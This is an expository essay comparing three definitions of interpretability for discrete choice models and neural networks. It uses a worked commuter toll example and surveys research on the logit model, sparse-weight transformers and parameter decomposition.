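# Three definitions of interpretability for neural network models, and why unreadable weights do not mean no explanation

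## Choice models, neural networks and the dispute over "interpretable"

A discrete choice model is a statistical model of how people pick one option from a short list, such as car or train. Transport planners estimate these models from records of past choices, then use them to predict how people would respond to a change such as a new toll or a faster train. The standard version goes back to the economist Daniel McFadden in the early 1970s.

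Neural networks can fit the same records. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them so that the formula's outputs match the data. Networks often predict choices somewhat better than the older models do, but the usual complaint is that they are not "interpretable". Researchers have used that word in at least three senses: that each number in the model has a meaning, that the model's form comes from theory rather than data, and that the readable part of a mixed model recovers its true values. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, compared the three and doubted that any of them shows whether a planner can use a model. One small example covers most of the technical background needed to follow the dispute.

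### Utility and the logit formula

Choice modellers give each option a score for each person, and they call the score utility. The higher an option's utility, the likelier the person is to choose it. The analyst decides which variables enter the score and how they combine, and that decision is the model's specification. In the commonest specification utility is a plain weighted sum, so for a trip

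V = (time coefficient × minutes) + (cost coefficient × dollars)

The two multipliers are taste coefficients. Each is the change in utility when its attribute rises by one unit. Both should be negative, since people dislike long trips and high fares. Real models usually add a constant for each option and often facts about the traveller, such as income.

A logit model turns utilities into probabilities. If V_i is the utility of option i, the probability that the person chooses i is

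P(i) = exp(V_i) / (sum of exp(V_j) over all options j)

Exponentiating makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The output is a probability because the measured variables leave out part of what matters to the traveller, as Small (2005) explains in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*. McFadden derived the formula from an assumption about that missing part. Adding 10 to every option's utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences in utility. With two options, the formula simplifies to P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(V_2 − V_1)).

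*The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter of an online course text on travel choices, shows how to estimate the coefficients from data, using three travellers and a single time coefficient. The first traveller took a 30-minute car trip over a 50-minute bus trip. The second took the car although the bus was ten minutes faster. The third took the bus, which was ten minutes faster than the car. For any trial value of the coefficient, the formula gives a probability for each of these three choices, and the product of the three is the likelihood of the sample. The estimate is the value that maximises this likelihood, −0.076 per minute. If all three travellers had picked the faster option, the likelihood would have kept rising as the coefficient grew more negative, and no value would have maximised it.

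### A two-dollar toll

A commuter can drive or take the train. The time coefficient is −0.05 per minute and the cost coefficient is −0.20 per dollar. Driving takes 30 minutes and costs $8, while the train takes 40 minutes and costs $4. A planner wants to know how a $2 toll on driving would affect the commuter's choice.

| | Minutes | Dollars | Utility V | exp(V) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
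| Car, no toll | 30 | 8 | −3.1 | 0.0450 | 42.6% |
| Train, no toll | 40 | 4 | −2.8 | 0.0608 | 57.4% |
| Car, with toll | 30 | 10 | −3.5 | 0.0302 | 33.2% |
| Train, with toll | 40 | 4 | −2.8 | 0.0608 | 66.8% |

The toll lowers the car's utility by 0.4, which reduces the probability of driving from 42.6% to 33.2%. Out of a thousand identical commuters, about 94 fewer would drive.

Planners draw two further quantities from a model like this. One is the value of time, the money a person would pay to save a unit of travel time. It equals the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, which here is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 cents a minute (15 dollars an hour). The arbitrary scale of utility cancels in the division, which is one reason economists like such ratios. Small fitted a logit model to 771 San Francisco Bay Area commuters surveyed before the region's rapid transit system opened. They valued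 time inside a vehicle at 49 percent of their after-tax wage, and time spent walking, waiting and transferring at 129 percent.

Elasticity is the percentage change in the probability of a choice when an attribute rises by one percent. *The Multinomial Logit Model* derives it as the coefficient times the attribute times (1 − P), where P is the probability of the choice. For the cost of driving in the example, this is −0.20 × 8 × 0.574, or about −0.92, so a one percent rise in cost lowers the probability of driving by about 0.92 percent. This figure is accurate only for small changes. The toll raises the cost by 25 percent, and multiplying that by the elasticity predicts a 23 percent fall in the probability, while the logit formula for the probability gives 22 percent. Once the toll is in place, the elasticity is about −1.34 with the same coefficients, because the cost is higher and the probability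 of driving is lower.

A well-known defect of the logit formula is that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on those two options. Suppose a commuter drives with probability two-thirds and takes a blue bus with probability one-third. A rival company then starts running red buses on the same route, at the same times, in the same vehicles. Bus riders should split between the two colours, leaving the probability of driving unchanged. But the logit model has to keep the car twice as likely as the blue bus and the two buses equally likely, so the probability of driving falls to one half. An analyst could read every coefficient in the model, and its prediction of how many commuters drive would still be wrong.

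### A logit model is a network with no hidden layer

A feed-forward neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A common function replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then takes a weighted sum of the hidden units' values for each option. Finally, it turns these sums into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total of the exponentials, a step machine-learning researchers call softmax.

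That final step is the logit formula. Without the hidden layer, the weighted sums act directly on minutes and dollars, and the network is a logit model. *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Neural Networks* (Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi, 2018) sets out the equivalence term by term. The sums are the utilities. Training minimises cross-entropy, which is the negative of the log-likelihood, so training the network is the same as estimating the logit. The toll example uses the same time coefficient for car and train, so a network with no hidden layer matches it only if the two options share their weights. Sifringer and colleagues arrange this by applying one small set of weights to each option in turn.

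None of this was new in 2018, since Bentz and Merunka had pointed out the likeness in 2000, as Han and colleagues note. But the two fields had developed separate vocabularies. *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues, 2021) includes a small dictionary to translate between them. Choice modellers say "estimation" where machine-learning researchers say "training", "parameter" for "weight", and "alternative" for "output class".

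So the readable model and the "black box" differ by a layer in the middle. In the toll example, that layer could have three hidden units. The car unit computes 0.05 × car minutes + 0.20 × car dollars, which is 3.1 before the toll. The train unit computes the same sum for the train, which is 2.8. The threshold unit computes car dollars minus 9 and, because of the bend, stays at zero until driving costs more than 9 dollars. The car's utility is then −(car unit) − 0.3 × (threshold unit), and the train's utility is −(train unit).

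Before the toll, this network gives the same 42.6% probability of driving as the logit model. After the toll, driving costs 10 dollars, the threshold unit is 1, and the car's utility drops to −3.8. The probability of driving is then 26.9%, compared with 33.2% in the logit model. If nobody in the data paid more than 9 dollars to drive, both models fit the records equally well, but their predictions for driving after the toll, the only thing the planner asked about, differ by more than six percentage points.

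Training would not produce such a tidy network. Every input usually feeds every hidden unit, so the effect of a dollar spreads over many weights, and no single weight is the cost coefficient. The network that Sifringer and colleagues attached to a logit model had about 250 trained parameters, while their benchmark logit model had nine.

With a neural network, an analyst doesn't have to guess at a 9-dollar threshold in advance, because training can find one if the data contain it. Searching for a good specification by hand is slow and rather subjective, and a wrong one can bias the coefficients. How much accuracy a network gains is less clear. *A Neural-embedded Discrete Choice Model* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020, revised 2022) cites a comparison by Wang and others of eleven machine-learning classifiers with three kinds of choice model on three datasets. Deep networks and ensembles (groups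 of models that pool their predictions) did 3 to 4 percent better on average, but badly tuned networks could do worse than a choice model. An earlier network with four hidden layers, by Nam and others in 2017, only matched refined versions of the logit. These gains are useful when prediction is the only goal, but a planner who wants to price a road needs more than accurate predictions.

### Three meanings of one word

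Han and colleagues start from that need. Their project grew out of Han's 2019 MIT dissertation, *Neural-embedded discrete choice models*, and aimed to put a neural network inside a choice model while keeping what planners value in choice models. Researchers generally agreed that networks lacked interpretability, but few defined it, so the 2020 paper lists the meanings then in use.

1. A model is interpretable if each of its parameters has a meaning. A logit coefficient is the effect of one attribute on utility, a taste; a single weight in a network has no specific meaning.
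2. A model is interpretable if its specification comes from outside knowledge and not from the data. A network fails here even if it mimics the true function, because mimicry does not supply a theory of why the inputs lead to the choice.
3. A model is interpretable if it recovers the true parameter values in the interpretable part of its utility. This definition comes from Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi, and it suits a hybrid model, in which the analyst writes one part of the utility by hand and a network learns the rest.

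Han and colleagues concede that a neural network is not interpretable under the definitions based on parameter meaning and on theory. They add that these two definitions "are not meaningful measures for model usability", but don't argue for this claim directly. The reader has to infer the reasoning from the rest of the paper, where usability means being able to tell a planner how a particular group of travellers will respond to a higher toll or a new subway line.

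The red-bus model shows why someone might reach this verdict. Its coefficients are readable and its form comes from theory, but it gives a bad answer, so satisfying both definitions is not enough. Still, "not meaningful" is a stronger claim, and it seems too strong. *The Multinomial Logit Model* tells students to reject any specification that yields a positive coefficient on travel time or cost. An analyst can make that check at a glance, before running any scenarios, because the coefficient has a meaning. The meaning of parameters therefore has some bearing on a model's use, though it falls well short of guaranteeing good answers.

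The objection to the recovery definition is that the network's part still contributes to every prediction, however accurate the hand-written part is, and can still produce what-if answers that make no sense. Han and colleagues also call the line between the two parts subjective, since the analyst chooses which variables go where. They also describe the view they think is most popular, that a model is interpretable if one can compute quantities such as elasticities and values of time from it. They find this too weak because the computed values may be absurd. They ask instead for credible what-if answers at the disaggregated level, meaning for one person, one market segment or one trained model, not just for an average over many.

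The three-way list appears in the February 2020 version but not in the July 2022 revision, which has the same title and abstract as the published article, *A neural-embedded discrete choice model* (*Transportation Research Part B*, 2022). In the revision, Han and colleagues also drop the verdict, and they sort the literature by whether a human can understand how a model works or can only extract useful information from it afterwards. They keep parameter meaning as the "conventional view" of the black box, mention the recovery definition in a sentence beside it, and omit the definition by theory. Their own definition still depends on credible answers to what-if questions, but it no longer mentions "but for" questions, which ask what would have happened otherwise.

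In the same journal and the same year, Dubey, Cats and colleagues (2022) objected in *A multinomial probit model with Choquet integral and attribute cut-offs* that most studies combining theory with machine learning claim to keep interpretability but use a notion of it that is disconnected from the behavioural meaning of parameters. They also objected that flexible models do not guarantee monotonicity, the requirement that a response goes one way only, so that a higher cost never makes an option more attractive. This second objection is separate from the first, because monotonicity concerns how a model's predictions change with price. Dubey's team and Han's both want monotonicity.

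### The wider argument over the word

Choice modellers inherited the confusion from machine learning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept" but several distinct ideas. He divided them into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from a model after training. Han's team later adopted this division. Parameter meaning is close to what Lipton calls decomposability, a kind of transparency in which every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. He also questioned the practice of classing linear models as interpretable and deep networks as not, since a linear model with enough variables can be harder to understand than a compact network.

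A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that the usual ways of evaluating interpretability rest on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They define interpretability loosely, as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and focus mostly on how to test it. Researchers can watch experts use an explanation on a real task, give ordinary people a simplified task, or score the model on a formal proxy without involving people. All three definitions from choice modelling are formal proxies, so an analyst can check any of them without finding out whether a planner makes better decisions with the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once experiments on people have validated them.

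Nearly a decade later, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still describes the formal conditions that make a model and its parameters interpretable as unsettled, before proposing its own. In physics, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) separates two terms. Interpretability concerns a model's structure and whether a person can follow or approximate its workings, and explainability concerns whether a person can connect those workings to what the field already knows. This distinction loosely resembles the one between parameter meaning and theory. But the definition by parameter meaning needs both interpretability and explainability, because seeing that −0.20 multiplies dollars is a matter of structure, while calling it a taste for money already requires some economics.

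## The first definition: every parameter has a meaning

The cost coefficient of −0.20 in the toll example is about as meaningful as a parameter can be, so it makes a good standard for the rest. An analyst can name it as the taste for money. It is identified, meaning that the data and the model's form allow only one value for it. The analyst can also describe the effect of changing it without running the model. Moving it from −0.20 to −0.21 widens the gap in utility between two options by 0.01 for every dollar of difference in their prices, whoever is travelling.

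Published definitions cover parts of this. Lipton's decomposability requires inputs as well as parameters to be interpretable, which rules out a model with tidy coefficients on anonymous or heavily engineered variables. In *How to Explain Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021) call a model explainable if one can know the global impact of each parameter on the output. They add that a derivative is not enough. A derivative gives the effect of a small change at one input, and the effect may be quite different at another. Neither definition mentions identification, but a parameter cannot mean very much if it could take many different values without changing any prediction.

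### What a logit coefficient measures

Logit coefficients meet this standard only in part. The trouble starts with the part of utility that the analyst does not observe. Write a traveller's full utility for an option as

U = (a × minutes) + (b × dollars) + (s × e)

Here a and b are the traveller's tastes, e is a random term with a standard spread, and s sets the size of the unseen part. The traveller takes the option with the highest U. Dividing every U by s doesn't change the ranking of the options, so every choice in the data stays the same. The analyst therefore cannot separate tastes from noise using the data, and estimates a/s and b/s.

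Suppose commuters in a second city have exactly the same tastes, but the unseen part of their utility varies twice as much, perhaps because the survey there did not ask about parking. Their estimated coefficients will be −0.025 per minute and −0.10 per dollar, half the values in the first city. The value of time is still 25 cents a minute, because s cancels in the ratio. But the toll lowers the probability of driving from 46.3% to 41.3%, a drop of about 5 percentage points, compared with 9 in the first city. An analyst who compared the two cost coefficients would wrongly conclude that people in the second city care half as much about money. Using the first city's coefficients for the second would predict almost twice the true response.

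The sign of a coefficient can also change with the model's other features. Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model can be fragile. In his example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 old people, 800 of them vaccinated, and 1,000 young people, 200 of them vaccinated. Among the old, 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the rates are 1% and 2%. The vaccinated catch flu at half the rate of the unvaccinated in each group, but overall 82 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch it, compared with 56 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. Vaccination therefore has a positive coefficient in a model without age and a negative one when age is included.

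The same thing can happen with fares. If more expensive trains are more comfortable and the data don't include comfort, the cost coefficient partly reflects the appeal of comfort and may even turn positive. Checking the sign catches the worst cases, but it misses a coefficient that has the right sign and is half the correct size.

"The taste for money" is therefore shorthand for the coefficient's full meaning, which is the change in utility per dollar, in units of this data set's noise, given the other variables in this model. The coefficient still has a meaning, but that meaning depends more on the data set and the model than the usual phrase suggests.

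### Why ordinary network weights fail

Several things keep a single network weight from having a meaning, and they are not equally serious.

The order of the hidden units is arbitrary. If an analyst swaps two units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. Seven hidden units have 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 equivalent orderings, so the weight from the dollars input to the fifth unit may have a different role from one training run to the next.

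Scale is arbitrary too, at least for units that use ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying everything that enters such a unit by a positive number and dividing everything that leaves it by the same number doesn't change the network's output. For example, 2·ReLU(0.5x) equals 0.1·ReLU(10x) for every x. The threshold unit in the toll network computes car dollars minus 9, and the network then multiplies the result by −0.3. The unit could just as well compute 100 times car dollars minus 900, with the network multiplying the result by −0.003. The weight on dollars would then be 100 instead of 1.

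Neither kind of freedom prevents the parameters from having a meaning. Logit models also have a free scale, and modellers handle it by fixing the scale of the noise and comparing ratios. In the threshold unit, the bend stays at 900/100 = 9 dollars in every version, and the extra loss of utility per dollar beyond it stays at 100 × 0.003 = 0.3. One could sort the units by some rule and set each unit's incoming scale to one to get a single set of numbers.

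That would settle the matter only if nothing else leaves the function unchanged. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) prove a version of this in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. They consider rules that turn one complete set of weights into another, work for every possible setting of the weights, and are smooth in a strong technical sense. Any such rule that always preserves the network's function must be a reordering combined with a positive rescaling. The number of independent ways the function can vary is therefore the number of weights minus one for each hidden unit. A toll network with four inputs, three hidden units and one output (the difference in utility between car and train) has 19 adjustable numbers, but its function can vary in only 16 independent ways. For networks built on tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, Deng, Shen and Xiong cite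 a comparable result by Sussmann from 1992, with sign flips in place of rescaling.

The theorem covers only rules that work for all networks of a given shape, so a particular network may have further equivalents. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports a proof by Phuong and Lampert that every architecture includes some networks with no equivalents beyond reordering and rescaling. It also shows that other networks do have extra equivalents, and that these are not isolated cases. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023), Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick estimated the probability that a randomly initialized network has no extra equivalents. This probability fell towards zero as they added layers, and rose towards one as they made the layers wider and added inputs.

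Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a full answer that also covers networks of different shapes. Leaving aside degenerate cases, two ReLU networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 if and only if a finite series of rewriting steps leads from one to the other. The steps are the axioms of a logic in which statements can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. One of their examples replaces a single unit with three:

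ReLU(2x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x) + ReLU(−2x) + 1

In another example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), so a network with two hidden layers computes the same function as a network with one. In both examples, the two networks have different numbers of units in their layers, so no convention for sorting and scaling could pair up their weights. An analyst who fixes the architecture before training avoids some of these cases, but a wide layer can still hold either the one-unit or the three-unit version.

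Even if the analyst got past all of these problems and had one agreed set of numbers, the weights would still be hard to name. Raising one weight on dollars changes the response to price only for travellers for whom the unit is above zero, which depends on their travel times, incomes and the network's other inputs. The amount of the change depends on the weights further along. The size of a weight can also mislead. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of language models, describes "interference weights", large weights that appear to connect two parts of a model although the parts never interact on real data.

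### Networks with very few weights

Recent attempts to give weights meanings we can name come from research on language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. When each unit has only a handful of connections, the network can't easily spread a concept over many units.

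To see whether this helped, the team wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that could perform the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One of its units responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

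The bracket-counting circuit brought researchers closer to answering a what-if question. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao's team reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The team had used the meaning of the weights to predict a failure on inputs they had not yet tried, which is the best argument for the first definition in any of this work.

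Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable systems. For a choice model with a few hundred weights, the extra computation would hardly matter, but the loss of accuracy might, because at a fixed total size their sparser models predicted less well.

A readable circuit may also be a wrong description of the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main finding on models of short children's-style stories and then looked for cases where it fails. The search for small circuits found one of about 30 units with more than 95% accuracy even on a nonsense task, in which the "correct" word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. In another task, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the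 time when both people in the sentence had the same gender, while many of the extracted circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability. Drori attributes these failures to the method of extracting circuits and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

### Removing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report a test that examines a single weight over ordinary text. The test keeps the whole model instead of isolating a circuit, and it doesn't require choosing a task in advance. It is the most direct test so far of whether individual network weights have meanings.

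They remove a weight by setting it to zero, then run the intact and altered models over the same text and compare their predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position. The weight matters where the predictions differ most. They collect the positions that account for 90% of the total difference, each with eight tokens of context on either side, and give them to a language model (Gemini 3 Flash in the main runs). This model proposes 100 short Python rules per weight, each either true or false at any position, and they use the best one as the weight's explanation. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

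Choosing the best requires a score. Call the intact model's average prediction error L₀, and its error with the weight removed everywhere L₁. Now restore the weight only where the rule is true, and call the error L(rule). Restore it only where the rule is false, and call the error L(not rule). Then

recovery = 1 − (L(rule) − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L(not rule) − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the error from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it where the rule is true brings the error down to 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else brings the error down to 2.3409, so inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus inverse, here 0.9, and a weight needs at least 0.75 to pass. The rule must also be false at at least half the positions. Otherwise, a rule that is always true would get a perfect score and describe nothing. A random rule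 that is true at 40% of positions scores about 0.4, so a rule should not pass by luck alone.

A rule might still fit quirks of the text it came from. To guard against this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cut the text into 12 slices, used one to write and choose the rule, and scored it on slices the language model had never seen. Their strictest figure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its average score over ten unseen slices passes the bar and is reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get. They applied the test to Gao's sparse code model, a sparse and a dense model Drori had trained on the same stories, and Pythia-70m, a small public model with ordinary dense weights. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

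| Model | Same text as the rule | Unseen text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which none of these columns matches.)

The dense models look only moderately worse than the sparse ones on the text that produced the rules, but most of their apparent meaning disappears on fresh text. The ranking of the four models stayed the same when three other language models wrote the rules, although the rates moved by up to about 30 percentage points. Roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed the robust test. So sparse training makes individual weights easier to explain.

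Sparsity left most nonzero weights unexplained, with 85% failing the test even in the best of the four models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have explanations, but they count the zeros, which make up about 99% of the code model and are trivial to explain. They more fairly describe their rates as a lower bound, because rules about nearby tokens cannot easily express, say, whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight earlier tokens.

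They also acknowledge that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. By contrast, we know what the cost coefficient in a logit model computes, and it matters on nearly every trip. A rule that has to be false for half of all trips might well miss more than a quarter of the coefficient's effect, in which case one of the most readable parameters in economics would fail the test.

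### Splitting the weights into components

Single weights may be the wrong pieces to look at. In 2025 Braun and others, and then Bushnaq and others, proposed methods for splitting a network's weights into learned components and looking for meaning in those. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods and presents a successor that works on a small but complete language model.

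The methods write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called components. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which develops the same approach, explains each component as a pair of patterns, one that it picks out of the incoming numbers and one that it adds to the outgoing numbers. In a choice network with seven hidden units, the seven weights on dollars could form one component. Its incoming pattern would be the price, and its outgoing pattern would be what a dollar adds to each of the seven units. The component would therefore give the effect of a dollar on the whole hidden layer, which no single weight does.

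A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the result depends on the conditions that training imposes. The components have to add up to the original weights. Each should be simple, and as few as possible should be necessary for any given input. The model's output should also stay about the same when any combination of the unnecessary components is removed. Removing them all at once isn't a sufficient test, because two components could cancel each other, so that removing both has no effect but removing either one changes the output. The 2025 version by Bushnaq and others tried random combinations, and the 2026 version also searches for the most damaging ones.

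Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition could use up to 38,912 components but used about 10,000, with an average of 205 active at each position in a text. Many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "it", or conjunctions like "and" and "but". The number used stayed about the same when the team changed the maximum to anywhere from half to four times the original. This is encouraging for identification, because a method that divided the weights arbitrarily would probably have used as many components as it was allowed.

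The components' faithfulness is less certain. With all of them switched on, the model predicts almost as well as the original. With only those the method marks as necessary, it predicts about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. A 20-step search for damaging combinations did limited harm, but a 160-step search destroyed the model's behaviour. The team argues that complete robustness to such attacks would not be desirable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim worry more generally that learned components may reflect the pressures of the splitting procedure rather than the model's own computation.

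Even complete success would not satisfy the first definition as choice modellers state it. An analyst could name the network's components, but its individual weights would be as unreadable as before.

### Readable parameters and the toll

Suppose that commuters resent paying more than 9 dollars to drive, as in the three-unit network, so that 26.9% of them would drive after the toll. A logit model estimated on trips below 9 dollars meets the first definition about as well as any model can, but it predicts that 33.2% would drive. Adding more expensive trips to the data would not fix the model, because its single cost coefficient would have to average the gentle slope below 9 dollars with the steep one above.

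A network with seven hidden units can learn the bend from those more expensive trips and give the right answer. All 5,040 orderings of its units, at every scale, compute the same function, so the freedom that makes its weights meaningless does not change the forecast.

Han and colleagues found the same pattern in synthetic data, where they knew the true utility function. Logit models with the wrong form, including one whose coefficients vary randomly from person to person, had badly biased parameters and predicted poorly. Their hybrid model, TasteNet-MNL, uses a neural network to supply the taste coefficients. It recovered the true function and predicted as accurately as the true model, and no one had to interpret the network's individual weights. The comparison favored TasteNet-MNL because the logit models were wrong by construction, but it does show that readable parameters are neither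 necessary nor sufficient for right answers.

Whether a model meets this definition can depend on how it is written. Dong and colleagues convert a trained ReLU classifier into a wide network with one hidden layer, taking the new network's parameters from the boundaries between the predicted classes. Each parameter then has a clear geometric meaning, so by their definition a black box has become a white box. Both networks are meant to give the same classifications, such as which commuters drive and which take the train, though the new network has to refer back to the old one for cases unlike any in the training data.

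Knowing what parameters mean can still be useful. Gao's team predicted from the weights that their model would make mistakes on long lists. But they first had to trace a circuit through several layers, and they confirmed the prediction by running the model on long lists. A planner with a choice network can start by running it, adding 2 dollars to the price of driving and seeing what the network predicts.

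## The second definition: the model's form comes from theory

A planner can add 2 dollars to the price of driving and run the network to predict how commuters would respond, but the prediction doesn't explain why they would respond that way. The second definition listed by Han and colleagues requires that explanation. Outside knowledge has to fix the model's form, so a network that merely mimics the true function does not qualify.

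The second definition makes interpretability depend partly on a model's history. Suppose an analyst trains a network on commuters' choices, and it gives the same probabilities as the logit model for every possible trip, so its what-if predictions are also the same. Under this definition the logit is still interpretable and the network isn't, because the logit's form came from premises about behaviour and the network was learned from records. Whether that difference matters depends on what the premises contribute.

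### From self-interest to the logit formula

McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the main tool of urban transport planning in 1970 was the gravity model. Planners divided a city into zones and assumed that trips between two zones rise with the zones' sizes and fall with the travel time between them, imitating the physics formula for gravitational attraction. The model's form therefore also came from theory, but the theory was about physical bodies and contained nothing about why a person would take a bus. Planners could hardly use the model to predict the effect of rerouting one.

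McFadden started instead from the economist's premise that people act in their own interest. If tastes differ, the same fares and travel times lead some people to drive and others to take the train, with a tipping point between them. Changing the fare moves the tipping point. The share of people on each side is a probability that depends on fares and times. *RUM-NN* (Bagheri, Ghasri and Barlow, 2025) sets out three assumptions that turn this idea into a formula.

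The first is that each option's utility has two parts, U_i = V_i + e_i. The analyst can compute V_i from quantities such as minutes and dollars, while e_i covers everything the analyst does not observe. The second is that the person picks the option with the highest U. The third is that the e's are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

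Suppose for a moment that e_i equals x. Option i then beats option j if e_j is below V_i − V_j + x, which has probability exp(−exp(−(V_i − V_j + x))). Because the draws are independent, the probability that i beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. Multiplying the product by the density of e_i at x, which is exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)), gives

exp(−x) × exp(−S × exp(−x)), where S = sum of exp(V_j − V_i) over all options j

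The sum includes option i itself, whose term is 1. Since x could be anything, the last step is to integrate over all its values. Writing t for exp(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−S × t) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S, so

P(i) = 1/S = exp(V_i) / (sum of exp(V_j) over all options j)

This is the logit formula. For the commuter before the toll, S for driving is 1 + exp(−2.8 + 3.1), or 2.35, so the probability of driving is 1/2.35, or 42.6%, as before. If the unseen parts follow a normal distribution, the same reasoning leads to the probit model, whose integral generally has no closed-form solution.

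### What the theory buys

Analysts expect negative coefficients on time and cost because they assume people act in their own interest. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues, 2021) reports that analysts check the signs and relative sizes of their estimates, and often revise a model several times before they accept it.

The theory also lets us interpret a ratio of coefficients as a trade-off. Dividing 0.05 by 0.20 gives 25 cents a minute, but this is a price the commuter would pay only if the commuter actually weighs minutes against dollars. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues make the general point that the parameters of a theory-driven choice model have meaning only on the assumption that the model and its theory are correct, so the first definition of interpretability depends on the second.

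Perhaps the theory is most valuable for predicting how many people would choose an option that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a company plans an express bus that takes 35 minutes and costs 3 dollars. With the coefficients from the toll example, its utility is −2.35, and the formula predicts that 47.4% of commuters would take the bus, 30.2% the train and 22.4% the car. The analyst can make this prediction without data on bus trips because the theory describes every option by its travel time and cost. A network with one output for the car and one for the train has no output for a bus. A designer could fix this by applying the same weights to each option in turn, but that idea comes from the theory.

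This is harder with real logit models than the example suggests. They usually include a constant for each option to cover things like comfort. Past choices contain no information about the constant for a bus that does not exist, so the analyst has to set it by judgment.

Aboutaleb and colleagues give a more general argument for theory, using the demand for a product at different prices. The data usually cover a narrow range of prices. An algorithm that looks for the best fit checks the curve only within that range, so the curve's shape outside it is arbitrary. Assuming that demand changes smoothly doesn't help much, since smoothness restricts the curve only near the observed prices. To predict demand farther away, the analyst needs an assumption that holds at every price, such as that demand follows a straight line or never rises with price. Aboutaleb and colleagues think the main function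 of theory is to justify such assumptions.

Economic theory justifies only part of the model's form. It supports the assumption that a higher price never makes driving more attractive. The logit model and the three-unit network from the toll example both satisfy this assumption, yet they give different predictions for the toll. The logit extends a straight line beyond the observed prices, but self-interest does not imply that the tenth dollar makes driving less attractive by exactly as much as the fifth. Analysts mostly use straight lines because they are simple.

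### How much of a logit comes from theory

Theory therefore determines less of a logit model's form than the second definition implies, and it may determine more of a network's. A choice network ends in a softmax, which is the same formula as the logit. *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (Wang, Wang and Zhao, 2018) points out, citing a lemma McFadden published in 1974, that a softmax is equivalent to adding a Gumbel term to each utility and picking the highest. A deep network and a logit model therefore both fit random-utility theory and differ only in how they specify V.

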